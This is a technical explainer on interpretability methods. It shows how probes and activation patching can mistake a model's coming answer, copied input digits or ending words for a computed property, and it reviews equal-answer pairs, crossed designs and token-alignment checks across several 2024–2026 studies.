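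A probe can succeed by doing the arithmetic itself, using information about the inputs that is present at the last token. Merin added an irrelevant sentence about a park with 43 red benches and varied either the number or the color. In Ouro-1.4B, the minimal-pair probe identified both at the last token with at least 96 per cent accuracy. Information about the inputs evidently reaches the last token whether or not the model needs it.

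For example, suppose the activation holds nothing but copies of the digits d₁ and d₂, and every problem is an addition. A linear probe can give each candidate sum s the score

s · (d₁ + d₂) − s²/2,

which is highest when s = d₁ + d₂. With the digits 3 and 2, the candidates 4, 5 and 6 score 12, 12.5 and 12, so the probe correctly picks 5 although the model has added nothing. Kudo's problems mix additions and subtractions, so copies alone would not give a perfect score there, but they could raise accuracy well above guessing.

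### The copy ceiling

Merin therefore compares each probe with one that receives only the digits, coded as a vector with one slot for each possible value. The second probe's accuracy is the *copy ceiling*. If a probe on the activations does better, the model must have combined the digits in some way.

A plain sum would be a poor target for this comparison, since copies may be enough to read it perfectly. Merin uses the remainder after dividing the sum by 5. The simplest case, with remainders after division by 2, shows why that is harder. Let each digit be 0 or 1, and let the probe decide whether the sum is even. If the activation holds only copies, the probe's score has the form f(d₁) + g(d₂), and so

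score(0,0) + score(1,1) = score(0,1) + score(1,0).

The two even cases therefore can't both score above a threshold while the two odd cases score below it. The probe can get at most three of the four right, so the copy ceiling is 75 per cent.

Before the chain began, probes on Qwen2.5-7B's activations beat the ceiling by 12 to 38 percentage points on Kudo's problems. The model had combined the digits by then, but not necessarily by adding them. When Merin asked Ouro-1.4B to add two numbers, the *difference* between them was easier to read at the last token than the sum, although the task didn't require it. A general mixture of the inputs can make many such combinations readable at once.

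### Swapping the operation

To distinguish a computed value from a mixture, Merin changes the operation and keeps the digits. A model that computes b should favor the sum for "b = 3 + 2" and the difference for "b = 3 − 2", while a general mixture should favor the same one in both. Merin first removes the effects of the copied digits by regression and then measures how much of the remaining variance each value explains. Call these shares S₊ for addition problems and S₋ for subtraction problems. The statistic is

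I = ½ · {[S₊(sum) − S₊(difference)] + [S₋(difference) − S₋(sum)]}.

A constant preference for differences lowers the first bracket and raises the second by the same amount, so it cancels out. Merin then divides I by N, which is the average share explained by the value the problem needs.

The clearest positive result outside the controls came from Ouro-1.4B. In one version of the problems, the answer had the form a + b − c, as when a girl has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13. In the other version, someone takes stickers from her in the first step. The measurements were taken just before the model wrote the last digit of its answer. In problems that needed the sum, the sum explained 0.6 per cent of the remaining variance and the difference explained 0.4 per cent. In problems that needed the difference, the shares were 0.1 and 0.8 per cent. So I is ½ · (0.2 + 0.7) = 0.45, N is ½ · (0.6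 + 0.8) = 0.7, and I/N is about 0.64, or 0.63 when calculated from the unrounded shares.

To set a threshold for the ratio, Merin built 420 synthetic data sets from copies and general mixtures of the inputs, with no term for the sum or difference. The largest ratio among them was 0.19. Merin multiplied this by 1.5 and rounded up to get a threshold of 0.30, which none of 420 new synthetic sets exceeded. Ouro's result does exceed it, but the effect accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variance. Also, because a + b equals the answer plus c, a model that held its coming answer and a copy of c could produce the same result without computing a + b as a separate step.

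An earlier version of the test compared probe accuracies instead of shares of variance, and it failed a positive control. One token before Qwen2.5-7B writes the 5 in "b = 5", it must have some representation of b, but the test gave 0.017, below the threshold of 0.05 for a positive result. At that token, probes could identify even random functions of the two digits with 99 to 100 per cent accuracy, so accuracy could not distinguish the sum from those functions. The version based on variance passed two new controls, in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. But in small transformers that Merin trained from scratch, it also gave positive results at tokens where the value was present but unused, and for one of 270 synthetic sets. A positive result is therefore evidence that a value is present, but not that the model uses it.

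The revised test was inconclusive on Kudo's problems. The difference explained more variance than the sum for both additions and subtractions, and only a small part of this pattern varied with the operation. Merin saw the same pattern in the controls a few tokens before the model wrote b, so it doesn't show that b was absent.

### Patching the sum without its inputs

The protocol's test of use is a *clamp*, a form of activation patching that replaces only part of an activation. Let U be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions in which the average activation changes with b. The clamp replaces the activation h with

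h + UUᵀ(h′ − h),

where h′ is the activation from another problem. This gives h the other problem's values along those directions and leaves the rest alone.

The value of b changes whenever one of its digits does, so the directions for b overlap with those for the copied digits. Merin removes this overlap before applying the clamp. In a version of the task where the model writes only "b = 5, a = 6", clamping at the end of b's equation without this correction changed the b that the model later wrote to the other problem's b in 30 per cent of pairs. With the correction, it did so in 2 per cent. Clamping only the copied digit's directions did so in 96 per cent. The uncorrected result would have suggested that the model relied on an early sub-answer when it was mostly relying on a digit from the question.

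The corrected clamp can detect a value that the model uses. When applied one token before the model wrote b, the clamp changed b in 61 per cent of pairs, and random directions never did. Merin acknowledges that this is an easy case, because b is the next token.

### Pairs with the same answer

Kudo and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-7B answer without a chain of thought. It got 77.8 per cent of the problems right. Before the reply began, probes identified b with up to 69.1 per cent accuracy and a with up to 40.8 per cent.

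The answer the model is about to give is a confound here because, in problems of the form a = 1 + b, it is always one more than b, so activations that identify the answer also identify b. Merin first tried to remove the answer's directions from the clamp along with those of the copied digits, but this left only 35 to 54 per cent of b's directions. In the small transformers, a clamp that kept a similar share failed to detect a used value in two of five models, so a negative result would be weak evidence that b is unused.

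Merin's solution was to choose equal-answer pairs, such as these:

| | First problem | Second problem |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | a = 1 + b, b = 3 + 2 | a = 2 + b, b = 3 + 1 |
| Sub-answer b | 5 | 4 |
| Answer a | 6 | 6 |

Suppose we copy activations from the second problem into the first. If they hold only the answer, the model still outputs 6. If they hold b = 4 and the model uses it, the model should output 1 + 4 = 5. Since 5 is the answer to neither problem, it can't come from a copied answer.

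The predicted answer could still come from a copied digit, since replacing the 2 with a 1 also gives 1 + 3 + 1 = 5. This seems to happen at the end of b's equation, where the token is the digit itself. Replacing the whole activation there produced the predicted answer in 87 per cent of pairs. Replacing only the copied digit's directions did so in 88 per cent, and replacing only b's directions without the copies did so in 4 per cent.

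### Patching every token after the equation

If the model computes b from its equation and holds it for later, it might store b at one of the tokens that follow. Five tokens come before the space where the model produces its answer: the semicolon, the letter in the question, the question mark, and the "a" and "=" that open the reply. Merin replaced the whole activation at all five, after every layer at once, which avoids having to find the right directions for b.

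The table shows how often the answer changed to the one expected if b had been carried over. Each figure comes from 1,000 pairs that the model had answered correctly. The members of each pair differed in either the first or the second digit of b's equation.

| Activations replaced | First digit differs | Second digit differs |
|---|---|---|
| Five tokens, equal answers | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| The differing digit's own token, equal answers | 90% | 88% |
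| Five tokens, different answers | 8.1% | 8.3% |
| The differing digit's own token, different answers | 99.8% | 99.9% |

When the answers are equal, the five tokens have almost no effect, so the model does not carry b by itself past its equation. A standard probe still identified b at the last token of the question with up to 58 per cent accuracy, compared with 20 per cent for always guessing the most common digit. Kudo's probes could not have shown that the answer doesn't depend on this information.

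There is slightly more evidence for b at the end of its own equation. When only the first digit differs, the equation ends in the same digit in both problems, so a copy of that digit can't explain a change in the answer. Replacing the activation at the end of the equation produced the predicted answer in 6 per cent of pairs.

Equal-answer pairs cannot detect a finished answer being carried forward, because it would be 6 in both problems and would change nothing. They also miss b if it is carried together with the other number in the sum. Merin therefore repeated the test with pairs that had different answers but the same first equation, such as a = 1 + b. The five tokens now produced the other problem's answer in about 8 per cent of pairs. This is above zero but below Merin's preset threshold of 10 per cent, so the result is unclear. The model may carry a weak version of the answer, b and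 the other number together, or copies of the digits, all of which predict the same output when the first equation is the same.

Most of the 8 per cent came from the "=" in the reply. Replacing that token alone had an effect in 5 to 6 per cent of pairs, and replacing the other four tokens together had an effect in 1 to 2 per cent. Merin separated these effects after seeing the main result. If "=" counts as part of the reply, even this weak effect is consistent with Kudo's view that models don't derive the answer while reading the question.

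The answer seems to form in the late layers. In the equal-answer pairs, replacing the differing digit's token after layer 22 of 28 still produced the predicted answer in 70 or 40 per cent of pairs, depending on which digit differed, but replacing it after layer 23 did so in at most 2 per cent. The model may gather the digits late and add them, or it may look up a memorised result for the three digits without computing b.

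These results support Kudo's conclusion when the model answers directly. In a check on 40 pairs where the model wrote a full chain, replacing either of the question activations that Merin studied, from layer 12 on, never changed the b it wrote. The model restates b's equation in the chain and can compute b from there, so it doesn't need to compute b earlier, though it might do so anyway.

### A country that is readable but unused

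Questions with two factual steps show the same gap between what a probe can read and what a model uses. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and then from him to Yoko Ono. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) found that models identify the middle person in early layers and the spouse in later ones.

Merin used such questions to test the clamp on a value that a model uses but never writes. Qwen2.5-7B was given 1,038 cities in 25 countries and had to name the capital of each city's country. Merin took the activation at the last prompt token, which was the same in every question, and compared it with the average activation for each country. From layer 12 on, the closest average was the right country's 92 to 100 per cent of the time.

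Each country has one capital, so a method that detects the coming answer would score as well as one that detects the country. But replacing the whole activation at the last token had almost no effect on the answer up to layer 20. Replacing the whole activation at the city's token after any of layers 4 to 12 switched the answer to the other country's capital in 82 to 84 per cent of cases. Clamping the country's directions at that token did so in 79 per cent of cases, while clamping directions for the city's name or random directions had no effect.

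Replacing the city's activation after layer 16 switched 72 per cent of the answers, even though the last token already identified the original country. This is evidence against the possibility that the last token holds a backup copy of the country that would matter only if the city's token changed.

In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) found a similar pattern for single facts in four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts included "The capital of France is" and others about word forms and chemical symbols. In early and middle layers, replacing the activation at the item's own token, such as "France", changed the answer in 90 to 100 per cent of cases, while replacing the final token's activation changed it in about 2.4 per cent. In late layers the pattern reversed.

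Agarwal also found that the final token reflects the type of question in earlier layers than the particular answer. Copying its middle-layer activation from a prompt about the language of Japan into one about the capital of France tended to produce "French", so the model applied the first prompt's question to the second prompt's country.

### How far the arithmetic results reach

Merin is an independent researcher and the paper's only author, but registered most of the analyses in advance and published the code. The arithmetic patching covers one of Kudo's nine models and one of their five difficulty levels. All the numbers were single digits, b was at most 7, and Merin kept only problems that the model answered correctly. Few such problems exist, so a memorised lookup is more plausible than it would be for larger numbers.

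Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence from larger numbers in *All for One*. They studied how Llama-3-8B directly answers sums of three numbers, A + B + C, each between 0 and 100. For nearly the first half of the layers, they replaced each token's activation with its average over other problems that had the same token in the same place. An activation at B could then hold no information about A, so it could not encode A + B. After that, they let only the last token attend to the others, and for only two layers.

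The altered model still solved 99.5 per cent of the problems that the original solved. It can therefore add three numbers by collecting all three at the last token and adding them there, without storing A + B at an earlier token. The original model might still store A + B at an earlier token, because the experiment shows only that it doesn't have to.

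## Building pairs in which the answer does not differ

Merin could keep the answer constant in arithmetic because different numbers can add up to the same total. That method does not work for plausibility or harmfulness. A researcher has to choose the texts, and sometimes the question, so that the property varies while the ending or the answer stays the same. The table compares four ways of doing this and shows which explanations for a difference in activations each one leaves open.

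| Design | Example | What it keeps constant | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same opening, different endings | "Someone chilled a drink using ice." and "Someone chilled a drink using fire." | Everything before the last word | The last word, how expected it is, and the coming answer |
| Same-ending pair | "Someone chilled a drink using ice." and "Someone lit a candle using ice." | The closing words | The earlier words, how expected the ending is, and the coming answer |
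| Equal-answer pair | Two sums that both come to 6 | The correct answer | Any difference in wording, including the ending |
| Crossed design | Both openings, each with both endings | How often each opening and each ending occurs in each condition | Anything that depends on the combination, including expectedness and a coming verdict |

### Endings written to be wrong

Pairs with the same opening are the easiest to write, but people tend to write right and wrong endings in different styles. This happened in the Story Cloze Test, a 2016 benchmark in which a system reads four sentences of a story and picks the fifth from two candidates. For each story, the same crowd worker wrote both the right and the wrong ending, so differences in style between writers could not reveal the answer. The benchmark's creators also tried nine simple methods, and all did about as well as guessing.

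A year later, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, trained a simple classifier that used only the endings, not the stories. It labelled single endings as right or wrong with 64.5 per cent accuracy. When choosing between the two endings of a story, it was right in 72.4 per cent of cases, only 2.3 points below the best system at the time. The wrong endings were slightly shorter and had fewer pronouns and more negative words such as "hates".

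A 2018 revision of the test reduced the problem but did not remove it. In *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction*, Cui, Che and colleagues (2019) gave a stronger model only the endings, and it scored 80.6 per cent on the original test and 69.1 per cent on the revised one. With the stories as well, it scored 90.1 and 82.0 per cent.

A comparison of activations after right and wrong endings would pick up these differences in style whether or not the model had followed the story. One remedy is to use every ending twice, once where it is right and once where it is wrong. In one of the stories, Gina yells at a boy who took her pencils. "Gina was very angry" is the right ending and "Gina was very calm" is the wrong one. A second story, in which Gina comes home from a week of meditation, could use the same two endings, with "Gina was very calm" as the right one.

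### Same ending, different answer

When two texts end with the same words, the last word's own vector cancels out of the comparison, but the answer may still differ. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which traces how models represent whether something is alive, uses pairs such as "The robe was tailored by the" and "The robe was faded by the". The next word is likely to name a person after "tailored" and to be something like "sun" after "faded", so a difference at the final "the" could reflect either the concept of a living thing or the particular words the model is about to predict.

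The strength of this contrast varies widely between pairs. In the study, changing the verb shifted the model's prediction by between 3.4 and 4.5 for the robe in the four models tested, but by at most about 0.1 for a program "reviewed by the" or "encrypted by the". An average over such pairs mostly reflects the ones in which the verb nearly determines the next word.

### Different problems, same answer

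Equal-answer pairs also exist outside arithmetic. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces a method that ranks short phrases by how well they match an activation. In one pair, Llama-3.1-8B answered "Noor is the youngest" to two puzzles, one of which contained statements that contradicted each other. The method favored "contradiction between the statements" for that puzzle and "youngest person" for the consistent one. In another pair, Qwen3-14B answered 6 to two counting problems, but the activations matched phrases about combinations in one and permutations in the other.

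The upcoming answer cannot explain these differences, but the wording might. A puzzle with a contradiction contains at least one statement that the consistent puzzle lacks, and the wording of a counting problem usually indicates whether order matters. A third pair controls the wording better by using the same phrase sarcastically in one conversation and sincerely in another, with similar replies from the model. "Humour or irony" ranked 3rd in the sarcastic conversation and 4,930th in the sincere one, so the difference must come from the earlier context. Gong and colleagues offer these three pairs as illustrations, so they do not establish how often the method would find such differences.

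Changing the question can also make the answers the same. France and Germany have different capitals but are on the same continent, so a question about the continent has the same answer for both. For the sentences about ice and fire, the question could be whether the sentence mentions a person, which would always have the answer "Yes". However, the model may not compute whether an event is plausible when the question doesn't require it. A negative result would therefore be hard to interpret, though a positive one would be convincing.

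### Crossing the openings with the endings

The crossed design combines each opening ("chilled a drink" and "lit a candle") with each ending ("using ice" and "using fire"). Two of the four sentences are plausible and two are not, and each opening and each ending occurs once in each condition.

Write the activation at the full stop for opening c and ending e as

h(c, e) = m + a_c + b_e + g(c, e),

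where m is the mean of the four activations, a_c is the effect of the opening, b_e is the effect of the ending, and g(c, e) is the interaction, meaning whatever the opening and ending contribute only in combination. This does not assume that the effects simply add up. Any four activations fit the formula, because the interaction takes in everything the other terms miss.

The difference in means between the plausible and implausible sentences is

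D = ½[h(drink, ice) + h(candle, fire) − h(drink, fire) − h(candle, ice)].

The mean m enters twice with a plus sign and twice with a minus sign, so it cancels. Each opening effect and each ending effect enters once with each sign, so they cancel as well. This leaves

D = ½[g(drink, ice) + g(candle, fire) − g(drink, fire) − g(candle, ice)].

For a numerical example, let m = (4, 4). Let the opening effect be (0.5, 0) for the drink and (−0.5, 0) for the candle, and the ending effect (0, 3) for ice and (0, −3) for fire. The interaction is (0.5, 0.5) in the plausible sentences and (−0.5, −0.5) in the implausible ones. The activations are then:

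| Sentence | Plausible? | Activation | Score on (1, 7) | Score on D = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink, ice | Yes | (5, 7.5) | 57.5 | 12.5 |
| Candle, fire | Yes | (4, 1.5) | 14.5 | 5.5 |
| Drink, fire | No | (4, 0.5) | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Candle, ice | No | (3, 6.5) | 48.5 | 9.5 |

The two drink sentences alone give the direction (5, 7.5) − (4, 0.5) = (1, 7). This is (1, 1) from the interaction plus (0, 6) from the difference between ice and fire. On the candle sentences it fails badly, scoring "ice" at 48.5 and "fire" at 14.5. The same-ending pair with "ice" gives (2, 1), which is (1, 1) plus (1, 0) from the difference between the openings. The crossed contrast gives

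D = ½[(5, 7.5) + (4, 1.5) − (4, 0.5) − (3, 6.5)] = (1, 1),

which contains only the interaction.

Even this direction puts the candle sentences in the wrong order, scoring "ice" at 9.5 and "fire" at 5.5. Crossing removes the ending from the direction, but the ending is still present in every activation being scored, so a fair test must also be crossed. The two plausible sentences score a total of 18 and the two implausible ones 14, a gap that comes entirely from the interaction.

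One crossed set is not enough, because its interaction may come from something specific to that set. Chilling is associated with ice and lighting with fire, so a model that only matched cold words with cold words and hot words with hot words would produce the same pattern. Averaging over sets about baking, smashing and feeding would reduce the influence of temperature.

### What the interaction still contains

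The crossed contrast also contains how strongly the model expected the last word. Suppose the log-probability of the ending is −1 for ice and −8 for fire after the drink opening, and −2 for fire and −9 for ice after the candle opening. The same calculation gives

½[(−1) + (−2) − (−8) − (−9)] = 7,

so the endings are much more expected in the plausible sentences. Crossing does remove the general rarity of a word, because each word occurs in both conditions, but it does not remove how much a particular opening raises or lowers the word's probability.

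The researcher can calculate this number for every set and choose sets so that the average is close to zero. Most natural sets will have a positive value. Sets with a negative value have to come from unusual sentences, like the earlier one in which a microscope funds research. How well the last word fits its verb is harder to balance, because this fit often makes the event plausible.

A coming "Yes" or "No" is also part of the interaction if the prompt asks "Is this plausible?". The answer is "Yes" for the two plausible sentences and "No" for the others, so no amount of crossing separates it from plausibility. Reversing the question does. Let v be the part of D due to plausibility, and let r be the activation for a coming "Yes" minus the activation for a coming "No". If the model answers correctly, then

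- "Is this plausible?" gives D = v + r
- "Is this implausible?" gives D = v − r

The average of the two is v. With v = (1, 1) and r = (6, −2), the first question gives (7, −1), the second gives (−5, 3), and the average is (1, 1). The words "plausible" and "implausible" in the questions do not bias the average, because all four sentences in a set come with the same question and its wording cancels within each D.

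The cancellation is complete only if the model is equally accurate on both questions. With accuracies q and q′, the average is v + (q − q′) · r. Models are often less accurate on negative questions. If the accuracies were 95 and 80 per cent, the average in the example would be (1, 1) + 0.15 · (6, −2) = (1.9, 0.7), so a good part of the answer would remain.

Reversal also leaves the model's own judgment of plausibility, which may be wrong.

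### Checking the tokens

Two texts that differ in one word may differ in several tokens. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), which studies verb agreement across languages, keeps a pair of Spanish verb forms only if all their tokens match except the last. "Meto" and "metes" ("I put" and "you put") pass, because the model splits them into "met" plus "o" and "met" plus "es". "Conozco" and "conoces" ("I know" and "you know") fail, because one has three tokens and the other two. Words after such a verb would be one position later in one text than in the other, so a difference in their activations could partly reflect position.

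The requirement is stricter in a crossed design, because all the versions have to match. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how models use the form of drug names, swaps in invented forms to make four matched versions of each prompt. It keeps a set only if all four versions have the same token counts for both the drug names and the full prompt, which leaves 168 sets.

Two texts can have the same number of tokens and still not line up word by word. One might have a two-token subject and a one-token final noun, while the other has the reverse. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, prevent this for sentences of the form "The teacher near the lawyers", which the model should continue with "is" or "are". They require each of the five words to start and end at the same token positions in both members of a pair,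 and all the tokens after the subject to be identical. Each possible answer must also be a single token that leaves the earlier tokens unchanged when appended.

They also require the model to answer both members correctly. Checks like these can remove most of the pairs. Of 1,984 pairs for Gemma-2-9B, 337 passed the first stage, which combined correct answers with a test of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that approximates an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Further checks left 320 pairs and then 252. The last cut removed pairs for which alternative versions of the approximation changed the model's predictions too much, and was unrelated to token alignment. The final set is 13 per cent of the original, and it probably overrepresents sentences that are easy for the model.

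Keeping only pairs that the model answers correctly can also make the confound worse. In these pairs, one member has a singular subject and the other a plural one, so the correct answers always differ. After filtering, every singular subject goes with "is" and every plural one with "are". The bracket in the earlier formula for a difference in means is then 1, and no discordant cases remain. The filter is useful when both members have the same correct answer, or when half the questions are reversed, because it then ensures that the model's actual answers are balanced too.

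### Abstraction in everyday reasoning

A contrast can include the answer in its definition of a property, as *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) illustrates. Studdiford and Lupyan gave people and 46 language models short scenarios with a blank to fill. In one, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the coffee gets "warmer" or "colder". The right answer is "colder", and 79 per cent of people chose it. When stew replaced the coffee, less than 1 per cent chose "colder". Models were sensitive to similar details, and Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in such problems.

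To find out what happens inside the models, they sorted attention heads into two types. A head is *abstraction-sensitive* if its effect depends on the relation that matters, such as "North of", and *content-sensitive* if it depends on irrelevant details, such as whether the object is a painting or a vase. For each problem they wrote three abstraction contrasts and three content contrasts. They then replaced a head's output on the original problem with its output on a contrast, and measured how far this lowered

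LD = logit(correct answer) − logit(incorrect answer),

where a logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. A head's abstraction score is the average drop in LD over the abstraction contrasts, and its content score is the average drop over the content contrasts.

By definition, every abstraction contrast changes the correct answer and every content contrast keeps it. Suppose a head only passes on an answer computed elsewhere in the model. It adds 2 to LD when the answer is "North of" and subtracts 2 when it is "South of". In a "North of" problem, replacing the head's output with its output from a "South of" problem lowers LD by 4. Replacing it with the output from a "North of" problem about a vase changes nothing. The head gets an abstraction score of 4 and a content score of 0, although it holds no information about the relation beyond the answer.

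The way they calculated the scores makes this more likely. Testing every head in 15 models would have been slow, so they used an approximation that counts only a head's direct effect on the output. If h is the head's output on the original problem and h′ its output on the contrast, the score is

(h − h′) · (w₊ − w₋),

where w₊ and w₋ are the columns of the output matrix for the correct and incorrect answers. This is the part of the difference that lies along the answer direction. A head that represented "North of" for later heads to use, without pushing towards either answer itself, would score about zero. Studdiford and Lupyan found that the approximation agrees well with the effect of actually removing heads, but both measures use the same two answers.

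They also report that abstraction-sensitive heads tend to be in later layers than content-sensitive ones, which fits earlier findings that models compute more abstract things later. Heads that carry the answer would also be in later layers, since answers tend to form there in multiple-choice questions and arithmetic.

The appendices do not resolve the objection. One labels the abstraction contrasts "answer-flipping". A second set of materials, designed to vary only the object, still uses abstraction contrasts that change the answer in all six scenarios. For example, when Ali knocks over a glass, replacing an empty glass with a full one changes the answer from "dry" to "wet". Some analyses control for the model's own answer scores, but only after the heads have been selected, when they are used to predict human accuracy. With that control, the abstraction-sensitive heads added little to the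 prediction. This fits the idea that they mostly carry the answer, although the content-sensitive heads also added much less than they did without the control.

The model's mistakes complicate the objection. Gemma-4-12B, the main model in this part of the study, was right only 61 per cent of the time, and the contrasts were not limited to problems it got right. Its actual answer must therefore have stayed the same in some abstraction contrasts and changed in some content contrasts. A head that carried the model's answer could also get a content score, so the two types of contrast separate such heads less cleanly than they would if the model were always right.

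Removing heads does not settle the matter either. Removing the content-sensitive heads sharply reduced the correlation between the model's answers and human accuracy, whereas removing the abstraction-sensitive heads reduced it less than removing random ones. Studdiford and Lupyan take this as evidence that content drives the human-like answers. But if the abstraction-sensitive heads only strengthen an existing answer, removing them could shrink every LD without changing the order of the problems. For example, halving LDs of 6, 2 and −4 to 3, 1 and −2 would leave their correlation with human accuracy unchanged.

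On the other hand, removing the abstraction-sensitive heads hurt the model's accuracy less than removing the content-sensitive ones. This would be surprising if the abstraction-sensitive heads were the main ones carrying the correct answer, though other heads may carry it too. The evidence that content affects both the model's behavior and its heads is fairly strong, because the content contrasts at least keep the correct answer constant. It is much less clear that the abstraction-sensitive heads are actually abstract.

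A crossed set of problems could test this. Suppose a painting is either in front of Ali or behind him, and Ali either turns around or sits down. The correct final position of the painting is then:

| Starting position | Ali turns around | Ali sits down |
|---|---|---|
| In front of Ali | Behind | In front of |
| Behind Ali | In front of | Behind |

Each starting position leads to each answer once, so the average difference between the two rows reflects the starting position and not the answer. Here the property is the average effect of a row and the answer is the interaction, whereas in the plausibility sentences the property was the interaction.

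The table also contains equal-answer pairs for patching. The answer is "behind" both when the painting starts in front and Ali turns around, and when it starts behind and Ali sits down. Suppose a researcher copies a head's output from the sitting problem into the turning problem. If the head carries only the answer, the answer would stay "behind". If it carries only the starting position, the rest of the model would receive a problem in which the painting starts behind Ali and Ali turns around, so the answer should change to "in front of". As in the arithmetic pairs, that is the correct answer to neither original problem. The researcher would have to measure the full effect of the replacement, because the approximation leaves out what later heads do with the information.

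### Properties without a clean pair

In written text, some word always has to change. A writer who wants to convey anger has to choose different words or describe a different situation, and those words remain a possible explanation for any difference. Speech allows a stricter comparison. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) pairs recordings of the same speaker saying the same words, taken from two collections of acted emotions, so any difference must come from how the person speaks. Even with fixed scripts, only 866 of 1,014 clips from one collection and 474 of 1,000 from the other had a suitable partner.

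Some properties belong to the ending itself, such as whether a text has an inconceivable ending like "yesterday" or closes with an insult. The researcher can vary the insult, but cannot compare texts with and without the property while keeping the last word the same.

Other properties can't be separated from the answer because they are the answer. For example, no pair can vary whether a model is about to refuse and keep the answer the same. Researchers can vary only the wording, such as by having the model decline with "Sorry" in some prompts and "No" in others. This can separate the decision to refuse from the first word of the refusal, but not from the response as a whole.

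When the property under study is harmfulness, researchers can hold the end of the prompt constant, but usually not the model's answer. They can put the same question, such as how to open a locked car, after a sentence about lost keys or a sentence about a neighbor who is away, but a well-trained model will help in the first case and refuse in the second. Pairs with equal answers come mostly from discordant cases, in which the model refuses a harmless request or complies with a harmful one, and researchers have to find these among the model's mistakes.

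## Choosing which tokens to read and how to average them

When pairs with equal answers are rare, as they are for harmful requests, researchers can still reduce the answer's influence by choosing which tokens to read. Dimofte and colleagues note that researchers usually choose by rule of thumb, or by training a probe at every candidate position and keeping the best one. Neither method accounts for the coming answer, and searching for the best position can make the confound worse.

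### Fixed tokens, relevant words and averages

Dimofte and colleagues sort the rules of thumb into three families. Each makes a different assumption about where the model represents the property and is vulnerable to a different confound.

| Rule | Example | Assumption | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed position | The full stop, or the last token of the prompt | The model gathers the property there | The ending or the coming answer is there too |
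| A position tied to the content | The last token of a city's name | The model holds the property at the words it concerns | The identity of those words |
| An average or maximum over many tokens | Every token of a reply | The property is present at many tokens, or strong at a few | Format and length |

Averaging does not help with a minimal pair that differs only in its ending. In the "ice" and "fire" sentences, the first five of the seven activations are identical, so the difference between the two averages is

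(Δ₆ + Δ₇)/7,

where Δ₆ is the difference at the last word and Δ₇ the difference at the full stop. The average makes the difference smaller, but all of it still comes from the ending.

If the texts differ in many places, averaging reduces the weight of the ending but also makes the result depend on the kinds of token in each text. Suppose formatting tags make up 30 per cent of the tokens in one group of replies and none in the other. Even if ordinary words have the same mean activation in both groups, the difference in means is 0.3 · (m_tag − m_word), where m_tag and m_word are the mean activations of tags and words.

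Taking the maximum score over all tokens makes false alarms more likely in longer replies. If each token has an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, a 10-token reply has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one, and a 100-token reply has a 63 per cent chance.

No rule is best for every task. When *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) classified sentences on environmental, social and governance topics, the last token worked best for the environmental sentences and the maximum over tokens worked best for the other two. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) notes that an average can do better than the last token without showing which part of the text is responsible. Scoring every token and then averaging the scores, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does, can show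 how much each token contributed. For a linear score, the result is the same as scoring the average activation.

### Finding readable tokens without labels

In November 2026, Dimofte and colleagues proposed a way to find readable tokens without labels or trained probes. It uses the Jacobian lens, a tool that replaces the later layers of the model with a single matrix and so turns an activation into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Tokens with a high probability are those the model is disposed to write. For their mazes, they compiled a list V of several hundred tokens to do with direction, including "left" and "derecha", which is Spanish for "right". They then defined the *loudness* of an activation h as

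loudness(h) = log Σ p_v(h), summed over every token v in V,

where p_v(h) is the probability that the lens gives to v. They chose the layer with the highest average loudness and, in GPT-OSS-20B, the 20 loudest tokens in each chain of reasoning.

A linear probe trained on random tokens from that model predicted the next move with 75 per cent accuracy at the loud tokens and 66 per cent at random ones. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the figures were 43 and 35 per cent, and guessing would score 25 per cent. Accuracy still rose with loudness after the researchers excluded every direction word and the two tokens on either side of it, but it did not rise with loudness for words about the maze's contents. Loudness was less useful for choosing a layer, where taking the middle one worked about as well.

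A readable token can still reflect the answer. The list includes words for the four possible moves, so the method selects tokens where the model is disposed to name a direction. The coming move may well be present at those tokens. This suits a study of the move, but in a study of the goal's location, the same rule could favor the tokens where the model's plan is strongest.

The lens's own low accuracy at predicting the move complicates this objection. It was right only 27 per cent of the time at the layer Dimofte and colleagues had selected in GPT-OSS-20B. The loud tokens therefore seem to be those where the model processes direction in general, and the probe seems to find the particular move in a part of the activation that the lens reads poorly.

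A researcher could compute loudness twice, once for words about the property and once for the possible answers, and read the tokens where loudness is high for the property and low for the answers. The researcher would still need to test those tokens, since the lens can miss an answer that a probe finds. The method also needs more tests, because it has worked for one type of information in one kind of maze. The experiment on maze contents was inconclusive because the probes could barely read those contents anywhere.

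### The same full stop in different prompts

Many studies instead end every text with the same token, although the activation there still depends on the rest of the prompt. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured this dependence in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They trained linear probes on last-token activations to separate true from false statements, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one version, the model read only a statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France." In another, the statement came between the question "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:".

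For simple facts, the two versions gave almost perpendicular directions. One version ends in a full stop and the other in a colon, so Poulis and colleagues also tried other combinations.

| Before the statement | After the statement | Final token | Direction compared with the bare statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | "Answer:" | Colon | Very different |
| The question | "Answer." | Full stop | Very different, to almost the same degree |
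| The question | Nothing | Full stop | Very similar |
| An unrelated sentence | "Answer:" | Colon | Different in most layers, but less so |

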